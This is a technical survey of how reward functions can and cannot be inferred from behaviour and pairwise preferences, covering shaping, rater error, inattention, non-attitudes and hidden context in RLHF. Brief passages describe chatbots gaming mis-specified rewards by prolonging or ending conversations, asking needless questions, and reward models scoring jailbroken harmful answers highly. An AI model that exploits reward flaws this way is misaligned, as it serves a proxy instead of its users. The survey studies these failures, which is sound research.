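| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences | Potential shaping with one common potential for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
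| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noise-free comparisons of all fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

Noise-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they give only an order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that either wins 11 or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. A consistent rater would rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss in both cases. Noisy choices would reveal the size of the prize through how often raters pick the win over the safe option. Detecting the difference would take a lot of data, because a logistic rater would pick the win 99.998% of the time for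 a prize of 11 and 99.988% for a prize of 9. The advantage of noisy choices also depends on the exact shape of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and on the assumption that raters add up the rewards in each fragment.

### The constant that depends on the prompt

In a chatbot comparison, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer. No state follows the answer, so shaping only adds a number that depends on the prompt alone. This number is the free constant for each question that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar pointed out, and no comparison can reveal it. Suppose a reward model scores two answers about basil at 3 and 1, and two answers about chest pain at −2 and −4. A second reward model that adds 10 to both chest-pain scores, making them 8 and 6, predicts every comparison equally well. The two models differ because of how their developers trained them, not because of anything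 the raters did.

The constant does no harm when a chatbot only has to find the best answer to a single prompt. It matters if a developer withholds every answer that scores below zero, or averages the scores by topic to see where the chatbot does badly. It also matters in long conversations, where a reply can affect whether the user writes again. If each turn scores about 3, training the chatbot to maximize the total score rewards it for keeping the user talking. If the developer subtracts 5 from every score, the same training rewards it for ending the conversation, even though both sets of scores fit the raters' choices equally well.

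### When the ambiguity matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, an analyst can ignore the ambiguity if every reward in the set gives the same $g(R)$, where $g(R)$ is whatever the analyst wants to compute from the reward, such as a prediction or a policy. For example, $R$ and $R'$ are equally good for predicting tomorrow's commute on the same route. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that a system that imitates someone can work well with the wrong reward, but an analyst who wants to know that person's preferences needs the right one.

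$R$ and $R'$ could lead to different predictions if a new bus ran from the office straight to the commuter's home. An analyst who had settled on $R$ would expect her to take it, since getting home at once is worth 10 and walking is worth 9. An analyst who had settled on $R'$, and took it to mean that arriving home is worth nothing, would expect her to keep walking. The predictions would agree if the second analyst applied the shaping formula to the bus ride, which would give it a reward of 10 under $R'$ too. But that analyst has only watched her walk and cannot know that the formula applies.

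Chance outcomes create another kind of ambiguity. Suppose it rains on half of the walks home. A walk worth 10 in any weather and a walk worth 25 when dry and −5 when wet have the same average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the rainy season raises the chance of rain to 90%, the average stays at 10 for the first reward but falls to −2 for the second, and a commuter with the second reward would rather stay in the café. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, then for any average value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome, so an analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that a walk home is worth the same in all weather, but the observed choices can't confirm that assumption.

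Changing how a person weighs the future can have the same effect. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$, and the benefit afterwards $30$. She discounts hyperbolically, as people often seem to, weighting rewards by 1 now, 1/2 one step later and 1/3 two steps later. Before joining, she values the plan at $-1-8+10=1$, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so she goes home instead.

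An analyst might want to know what a person would do if she weighed the future consistently, which is arguably closer to what she cares about on reflection. Skalse and Abate prove that this usually can't be inferred from her behaviour, even if the analyst knows exactly how she discounts. In nearly every environment that is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under consistent discounting, unless the consistent discount factor equals the weight she gives to a reward one step away.

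### Watching several people in several environments

Varying the environment can also help an analyst tell reward functions apart. Suppose a second commuter has the same rewards and the same noise but a discount factor of 0.5. In the café, under $R$, walking home now is worth 10 to her and waiting first is worth 5, so she should walk home now 99.3% of the time. Under $R'$, the two options are worth 0 and −1, so she should do so 73% of the time. Observing her choices over a few dozen evenings would be enough to distinguish $R$ from $R'$.

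Cao and colleagues prove that observing two such people can determine the reward up to an added constant. The two must share a reward function, act noisily in the way the model assumes, and differ enough in their discount factors or in how their actions change the state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain what counts as enough: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward.

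Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rank condition that an analyst can check. When only the discount factors differ, she takes the table of movements between states under one action, subtracts the table for each of the others, and stacks the results. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stack has a rank one less than the number of states. For the commute, with columns for office, café and home, staying minus walking gives

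$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

This has rank 2, so two commuters with different patience are enough. As with correlated features, passing a rank test doesn't guarantee a precise answer. Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 would also pass, but small errors in the observed choice rates would then cause large errors in the reward.

Observing more people cannot fully identify their reward function if the state includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather. A commuter may love or hate sunshine, but she acts the same either way because she can't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this in general and then show that the loss is often tolerable. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent around, they never recovered the true reward. But once they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, any reward that fitted all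 four also gave optimal behaviour under new wind patterns.

They also studied a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates for external reasons. The reward was not identifiable from two firms without the assumption that it was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, remaining capital and investment. With that assumption, they recovered the weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. Fitted preference models rely on the same kind of assumption, which helps only if the list of features is complete and the analyst has measured them well.

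Amin and Singh show that if an analyst can design environments with any rules of movement, the number of experiments she needs grows only logarithmically, even when the people she observes never make mistakes. She can recover their reward functions except for the scale and an added constant, which Amin and Singh regard as mere choices of unit. Their guarantee excludes people who are indifferent to everything, since such people could make the same choices as anyone else.

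All of these calculations use known discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests what happens when they are unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair that the researchers tried was compatible with some reward. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

### Do raters compare rewards or prospects?

Comparisons of fragments can distinguish the café from home only if raters add up the rewards inside each fragment and ignore where it leads. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. In one example, a car speeds toward a brick wall in the first clip, while in the second a car scrapes a wall but escapes a crash. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, although the first has the higher total reward because the scrape is penalized and the crash has not yet happened.

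Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret* instead, which is how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the fragment} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V$ is the most that anyone could still earn from a state. With discounting, as in the commute, $V(\text{end})$ is discounted too. Each step toward home then has a regret of 0, staying at the office has a regret of 0.9, and staying in the café has a regret of 1.

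If raters compare single steps by regret but the analyst assumes they compare them by reward, the analyst will infer rewards of −0.9 and −1 for the two ways of staying and 0 for both walks, all shifted by the same unknown constant. Getting home will then look no better than reaching the café, although the commuter wants only to get home. More comparisons would make the analyst more confident in this mistake. Even with the correct assumption, the analyst could not tell which place the commuter likes, because $R$ and $R'$ give every step the same regret. How much comparisons can reveal about a rater's values therefore depends on how the rater makes them.

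The unknown constant can also change which policy is optimal when a task can end. Cao and colleagues can disregard it because their decision problems never end, but the commute stops when she gets home. If every step of the original reward increases by 2, walking home from the café is worth 12 and staying there forever is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$, so the optimal policy is never to go home. Yet comparisons of equal-length fragments by total reward would not change. Knox and colleagues found that reward learning failed catastrophically in such tasks unless they fixed the constant by other means. Comparisons by regret avoid this problem because they determine which policies are optimal, even if they don't determine the reward itself.

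To find out which account fits people better, the researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out choices, the regret model gave the option people actually chose a typical probability of 57% (an average log loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for summed reward and 50% (0.69) for guessing. Regret therefore described the choices better than summed reward did, but still not very well.

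Knox and colleagues also used these preferences to learn rewards and trained simulated vans on those rewards. With few preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did, but with several hundred or more, both always did. The study covered only one task, and participants had been taught its rewards. The researchers suspect that training or interface design could lead people to compare in the way either model assumes.

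The models agree on two complete answers to the same prompt if the conversation ends there, because both answers start from the same state and nothing follows. They can disagree about a reply in the middle of a conversation. For example, a clarifying question gives the user no information, but it may lead to a much better answer, so a rater who thinks ahead will often prefer it. An analyst who assumes that the rater is judging only the reply itself will then fit a positive weight on asking questions. A chatbot trained on that weight could ask questions when it already has everything it needs to answer.

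## Can values be told apart from mistakes, inattention and habit?

An analyst can infer a commuter's rewards from her walks only by assuming a rule that links what the commuter wants to what she does. Nobody knows that rule for human raters. The rater who has two minutes for each pair of tax answers picks the longer one because she can't check the figures. An analyst who sees only her choices can explain them in at least four ways.

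| How she chooses | What she wants | Her choices reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer she wants more | Long answers | A value |
| Picks the answer that looks more accurate, and judges accuracy by length | Accurate answers | A mistake |
| Picks the longer answer regardless of what she wants | Nothing in particular | A habit |
| Picks the answer she wants less | Short answers | Perfect self-defeat |

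All four explanations predict the same choice on every pair, so more pairs of the same kind won't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a general argument from this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent what a person wants as a reward function $R$ and how the person behaves as a policy $\pi$. A *planner* $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the analyst knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and ask whether the analyst can infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

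Behaviour alone excludes no reward function, because a planner can ignore its input. Whatever $R$ is, the planner "do $\pi$ regardless" returns $\pi$. Every explanation also has a mirror image. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a perfect maximizer of $R$ and a perfect minimizer of $-R$ act identically. Watching the commuter in a second environment could help to separate her possible rewards, but it doesn't help here, because the maximizer and the minimizer act alike in every environment.

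The ambiguity matters when building an assistant to serve the person. Suppose the best available plan is worth 10 under $R$ and the worst is worth −10. A plan worth 4 under $R$ falls 6 short of the best. Under $-R$, the same plan is worth −4 and falls 14 short. The two shortfalls add up to 20 for any plan, so if the assistant can't rule out either reward, any plan it chooses may fall short by at least 10, half the largest possible shortfall.

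### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists can always invent rival explanations of their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would let an analyst tell values apart from mistakes. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the simplest planner that fits the behaviour on its matching reward produces $\pi$. A few more lines of code can wrap $\pi$ as a habit and set the reward to zero, so the habit explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. The same is true of a reward that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. Negating the reward in any explanation, and having the planner negate it back, adds only two minus signs. These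 comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the intended explanation is a single character.

These steps establish that some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the intended explanation, the one people would recognize as a fair account of someone's wants and errors, is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it must specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate and why it sways them less for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work have produced no simple recipe for separating wants from errors.

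This evidence is weaker than the proved steps. It shows that the intended explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and any program that reproduces that behaviour must be long. If people act on wants through a set of shortcuts, the shortest program for their behaviour might compute those wants and shortcuts. The intended explanation would then be the simplest, because the habit explanation would have to contain the same program plus some extra code. But the difference would be only a few lines, and its size would depend on the programming language rather than on anything the person did.

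If the data contain only the tax rater's hurried choices, simplicity favours the wrong explanation, because "she wants long answers" is simpler than "she wants accurate answers and judges accuracy by length". Suppose the data also show that she picks the accurate answer when she has an answer key, and that she reverses her choice when someone points out padding. An explanation based on length now needs an exception for each case, while one based on accuracy covers them all. Simplicity can therefore help identify the property that organizes her behaviour, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether she is seeking accuracy or trying to avoid it and always failing.

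A rater who consistently picks accurate answers might want accuracy and choose well, or want falsehoods and consistently choose the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations predict the same choices, but a chatbot built to give her what she wants would write accurate answers under the first and false ones under the second, whereas adding two minus signs to a physics theory wouldn't matter if its predictions stayed the same.

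### Assuming which acts are errors

To get further, the analyst has to assume something about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share many of them, since people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. The Bradley-Terry model includes the normative assumption that raters pick the better option more often than the worse one, which rules out the self-defeating rater. The model also treats the hurried tax rater as someone who values length, because it allows only random errors and hers are systematic.

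Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help separate their values from their mistakes. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob will probably lose. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the winning cards. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites. If an analyst could see that she estimated the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's face, the money explanation would be far more plausible. But the analyst would still need to know which of her mental steps was the estimate.

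Another approach is to study people's errors on tasks where their goal is known, and then apply the findings to other tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives the example of a player serving in a game. An analyst can presume that the player wants to win, and can then infer from the player's choices what the player believes about the effects of each action.

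Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gathered a large dataset of this kind for *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Their 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 guesses about whether a person or an AI model had written a short text, with AI-written tips on what to look for. They were right about 61.2% of the human texts and 41.2% of the AI texts, so they answered "human" roughly 60% of the time for both kinds. Without the true answers, an analyst could not have told this tendency to answer "human" from good judgment on a set of mostly human texts. The tips may have caused some of it, since they tended to list signs of human authorship for both kinds of text. The researchers trained a model to predict the guesses and used it to train an AI model to write better tips, which raised accuracy to 63.8% in a new experiment. Their model of human error was therefore accurate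 enough to be useful on the task it was trained on.

To use such a model to infer values, an analyst must assume that people make similar errors where their goals are unknown. Someone who is fooled by fluent prose when spotting AI text may not be making an error when she prefers it in a condolence letter, because she might want fluency there. Skalse and Abate report that other researchers ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried learning the errors and the rewards in separate steps.

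Developers can also build a known bias into the model by hand, or give less weight to feedback they expect the bias to affect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* objects to discounting all the feedback from a given type of situation. If tax questions lead raters to choose answers by length, discounting every vote on those questions also discounts the votes of raters who checked the figures.

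### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose will be exactly right, so the effect of small errors matters. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are robust to some kinds of error but very sensitive to others. A mildly wrong discount factor, or a mildly wrong account of where actions lead, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

The commuter shows how this can happen. In the café she walks home 73% of the time, which means that walking now is worth 1 more to her than waiting ten minutes first. Suppose the analyst knows that getting home is worth 10 and wants to find $c$, her reward for sitting in the café. With discount factor $\gamma$,

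$$10 - (c + 10\gamma) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 9 - 10\gamma$$

Her true discount factor is 0.9, which gives the correct answer of 0. An analyst who assumes 0.85 gets 0.5 and concludes that she enjoys the café. One who assumes 0.95 gets −0.5 and concludes that she dislikes it. More evenings of observation would make each analyst more certain of the wrong conclusion.

A model can fit a person's behaviour well even if its reward does not reflect what they value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the commuter in the café, rewards of −0.31 for walking and −1.31 for waiting reproduce her behaviour perfectly but do not show whether she wants to get home. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)*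 notes that a reward fitted under the wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

Biased perception can also be impossible to detect from choices alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones succeed. Suppose two sources of advice are right 60% and 80% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. She then sees success rates of 80% and 90%, so her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose sources really are right 80% and 90% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is which.

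Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect one kind of bias, in which a user explains away failures only when she is already confident in an option. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased one will probably stay with it. The test works because the researchers specify in advance how the bias depends on belief. It can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on belief, and it requires giving people bad results on purpose.

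### Close calls and hidden differences

Inattention is a more ordinary problem than self-defeat, and it probably affects many more comparisons. Xing models it by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, as the rater would see it after taking in all the relevant information. *Attention*, $\beta$, is zero or more and measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The *default*, $\eta$, is the effect of anything unrelated to value, such as the order of the answers or a familiar layout. The form comes from economic models in which people ration their attention because examining evidence takes effort. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can differ from pair to pair.

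When people guessed whether a human or an AI wrote a text, the log-odds of answering "human" were 0.46 for human texts and 0.36 for AI texts. The default toward "human" was therefore 0.41, and the true authorship raised or lowered it by only 0.05. An analyst can separate the default from the effect of authorship because the true authorship is known.

Preferences don't separate values from inattention. Suppose two answers differ by 0.2 in value and the rater attends fully, so $\beta=1$. Another two differ by 4, but the difference lies in a figure she would have to look up, so $\beta=0.05$. If she has no default choice, the log-odds are $\beta$ times the difference in value, which is 0.2 in both cases, and she picks the better answer 55% of the time. Xing calls the first kind of hard comparison close and the second hidden. A wrong choice in the hidden comparison loses twenty times as much value.

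Low attention also makes votes less informative. Even if the analyst knows $\beta$ and there is no default, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least $3.24/(\beta\Delta)^2$ votes. That is 81 votes in the example and 8,100 at a tenth of the attention. At zero attention, no number of votes would be enough.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

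Uneven attention can do worse than blur the differences between answers. In an example from Xing, three answers have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C might use the same method to work out a tax bill, so a rater can compare them line by line, while A uses a different method and is hard to compare with either. The example has no default, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

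| Pair | True difference | Attention | Actual log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon/3$ |
| A over C | 2 | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $8\varepsilon/3$ |
| B over C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon/3$ |

In every pair, most votes go to the better answer. But a Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The actual log-odds don't add up this way, since $\varepsilon$ is not $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon$, so the model can't match all three exactly.

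Write $x$ and $y$ for the scores of A and B, and fix C at 0. When the log-odds are small and each pair gets the same number of votes, fitting the model amounts to minimizing

$$(x-y-\varepsilon)^2 + (x-\varepsilon)^2 + (y-5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ to zero gives

$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon$$

and the solution is $x = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $y = 10\varepsilon/3$. The model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and beats B in a direct vote. B's score is high because its advantage over C was easy to see.

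More votes in the same proportions would not correct the ranking. But if raters compared A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the same calculation would put A first. So the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to show, even with unlimited votes and raters who choose correctly more often than not on every pair.

Votes alone can't separate value, attention and default, so a more flexible reward model wouldn't solve the problem. Whatever true values and attention an analyst proposes, some set of defaults makes the formula match the votes exactly. For example, the analyst could claim that C is the best answer and A the worst, and attribute the votes to defaults.

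The analyst can recover part of the answer by assuming that raters have no defaults. Because attention can't be negative, each majority must then favour the better answer, so in the example A is better than B and B is better than C. The sizes of the differences remain unknown, because values of 100, 1 and 0 would fit the votes as well as 2, 1 and 0, with different levels of attention. Ruling out defaults is also a strong assumption. If raters habitually favour bullet points, each bulleted answer gets a fixed bonus, which a Bradley-Terry model can include in its scores without fitting the votes any worse.

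### Cycles in chatbot votes

Uneven attention should sometimes be detectable in the votes. If a single score for each option explains the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$. Xing looked for loops with nonzero sums in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 chatbots.

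Scores could not account for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average, and would have exceeded the observed share less than 1% of the time. The excess is probably real, but it is small, and inattention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many users and many kinds of question, and pooling can create loops even if every user is attentive and consistent. Counting ties as half a win for each side made the result weaker ($p = 0.06$). The excess was largest for coding questions, whose answers are hard to check, but there was none for mathematical questions, whose answers are presumably hard to check too. The data for separate subjects were too sparse to show whether the excess depends on how hard answers are to check.

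### What response times and gaze can add

A vote records which answer won, but a website could also record how long the rater took. Xing examines what response times add in an experiment where the right answer was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while a single response time carried 0.035 bits. An analyst would still need many response times to estimate the difference.

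People also varied greatly in how strongly a given difference affected their choices. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly as the least sensitive. An analyst who pooled their choices and assumed everyone was equally attentive would be wrong about most participants.

Xing argues that response times could help separate near-ties from large differences that raters fail to detect. The experiment supports only part of this claim, because it varied the size of a visible difference but not how hard the difference was to notice. The hurried tax rater would choose the longer answer quickly, and her speed would look like a strong preference even though she had not noticed the wrong figure. Response times seem to measure how hard a choice felt rather than how much the rater overlooked.

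Response speed also varies with the person and the task. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within a group, such as one rater's choices. It treats the faster choices in that group as stronger preferences and trains the reward model to give them larger score differences. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The response times were simulated too, so the result shows that the method can use a link between speed and preference strength, but not how reliable that link is in people who rate chatbots.

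Gaze measures attention more directly. In the experiment with the bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step difference in angle. People may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so this doesn't show that looking caused the choice. But gaze could still show that a rater never looked at the paragraph with the wrong figure, in which case her choice is no evidence about whether she minds wrong figures.

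### Answers without a settled preference

All these methods assume that the rater has a preference. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion, and researchers now call such answers *non-attitudes*. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

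Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar effects in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In the PRISM conversations, they found 44 cases in which a participant scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contained only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also used the content of the exchange to classify cases, counting an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the exchange was too trivial to have a view about.

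The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Raters who were less consistent also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. A developer's decision about whom to exclude can thus change what a chatbot learns to refuse. But the new verdicts are not necessarily closer to what people value, because the filter also removes many of the more permissive raters, some of whom may sincerely hold those views. The rating scale could also explain part of the link between inconsistency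 and lower harm ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Missing values or poor measurement?

We should expect some inconsistency even from a rater whose view is perfectly stable. If her true rating is 60 and each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, two answers will differ by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. The same share of equivalent pairs in PluriHarms differed by that much. But errors of that size would make only about 3% of pairs differ by more than 30 points, and 16.7% did. A single level of random error therefore doesn't explain the data, and some answers must be much less reliable than others.

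An unreliable answer can come from someone with firm values. The person who rated the reactor requests at 100 and 0 may care a great deal about nuclear safety but have missed the danger in one of them because of its technical wording. In Xing's model that would be a hidden difference, and explaining the wording might have been enough to fix it. The three ratings of a greeting are harder to explain that way, because the exchange contains nothing to overlook. They may reflect no view, a slip with the slider, or a different idea each time of what the scale was for.

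A researcher could try to separate these cases by giving raters more time, explaining technical terms and asking again later in different words. If a rater's answers become consistent, the earlier ones were probably poor measurements of something she cares about. If they keep changing with the wording, she may have no settled preference to measure. Consistent answers don't prove that she already held the view, since she may have formed it while thinking about the question. Such a view is still relevant to a developer who wants to know what raters care about on reflection.

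Consistent choices don't prove that a rater holds a value either. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. The tax rater would also pass, because she picks the longer answer every time, regardless of wording or day, yet she would disown that choice if someone pointed out the wrong figure.

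## What do the weights describe when raters differ from one another?

Pooling votes from raters who disagree can produce a misleading weight, even if each rater's values are firm and consistent. Suppose half the users of a chatbot site like bulleted lists, with a weight of 1, and the other half dislike them, with a weight of −1. When two answers differ only in that one has bullets, the first group picks the bulleted answer 73% of the time and the second group picks it 27% of the time. The bulleted answer wins half the time overall, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes gives bullets a weight of zero. That weight correctly predicts a 50% chance that a random user will pick the bulleted answer, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that any of the users are indifferent to bullets.

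The pooled weight is also not always the average of the raters' weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The users' income is *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the choices but is not given to the model. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a nuisance, with a weight of −1, while the other 20% need it badly, with a weight of 6. The average weight is 0.4. But users choose the information in only 41% of comparisons, so the fitted weight is −0.34, and a chatbot trained on it would leave the grant out.

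The poorer users lose because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. Raising their weight from 6 to 60 would increase the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The average may not be the right target, though, because it assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

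### The fitted scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted over hidden context ranks options by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its opponents. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each option any score. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins then equal its actual wins:

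$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual ones.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
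|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the model ranks B first and predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time. Uneven attention can cause a similar reversal, but these raters are all attentive and consistent. B is arguably a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The three raters who prefer A could make A rank first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's Borda count to 40%. Raters who know how a developer will use their votes therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, and if they do, the fitted scores will partly reflect tactics.

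The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average preference if the differences between raters act like the same random noise on every option. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. If everyone picks what they prefer, 80% will vote against the grant information whether the other 20% would gain a little or a lot from it.

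Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. Raters for HH-RLHF judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model trained on their votes doesn't receive the objective behind each one. The researchers tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness votes and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where hidden context matters. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced how often one such model favored the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

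### When can one score represent the votes?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition. Each option must have a strength such that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two options' strengths. The Chatbot Arena votes seemed to violate this condition slightly. Pooling votes from different groups can also violate it, even if each group's votes satisfy it.

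Suppose half the raters score answers A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. Because log-odds add, a single set of scores that fits both results would imply that A beats C 83% of the time. A actually beats C 74% of the time, because the indifferent raters choose A half the time however far apart the other raters score the two answers.

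Passing the test does not prove that raters share values. Pukdee and colleagues show that a dataset always satisfies the condition if its builder draws the winner and the loser independently for each prompt. A developer might use no raters and take every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one. A Bradley-Terry model could fit such data perfectly by giving each answer the score $\log(p_+/p_-)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak chatbot write it.

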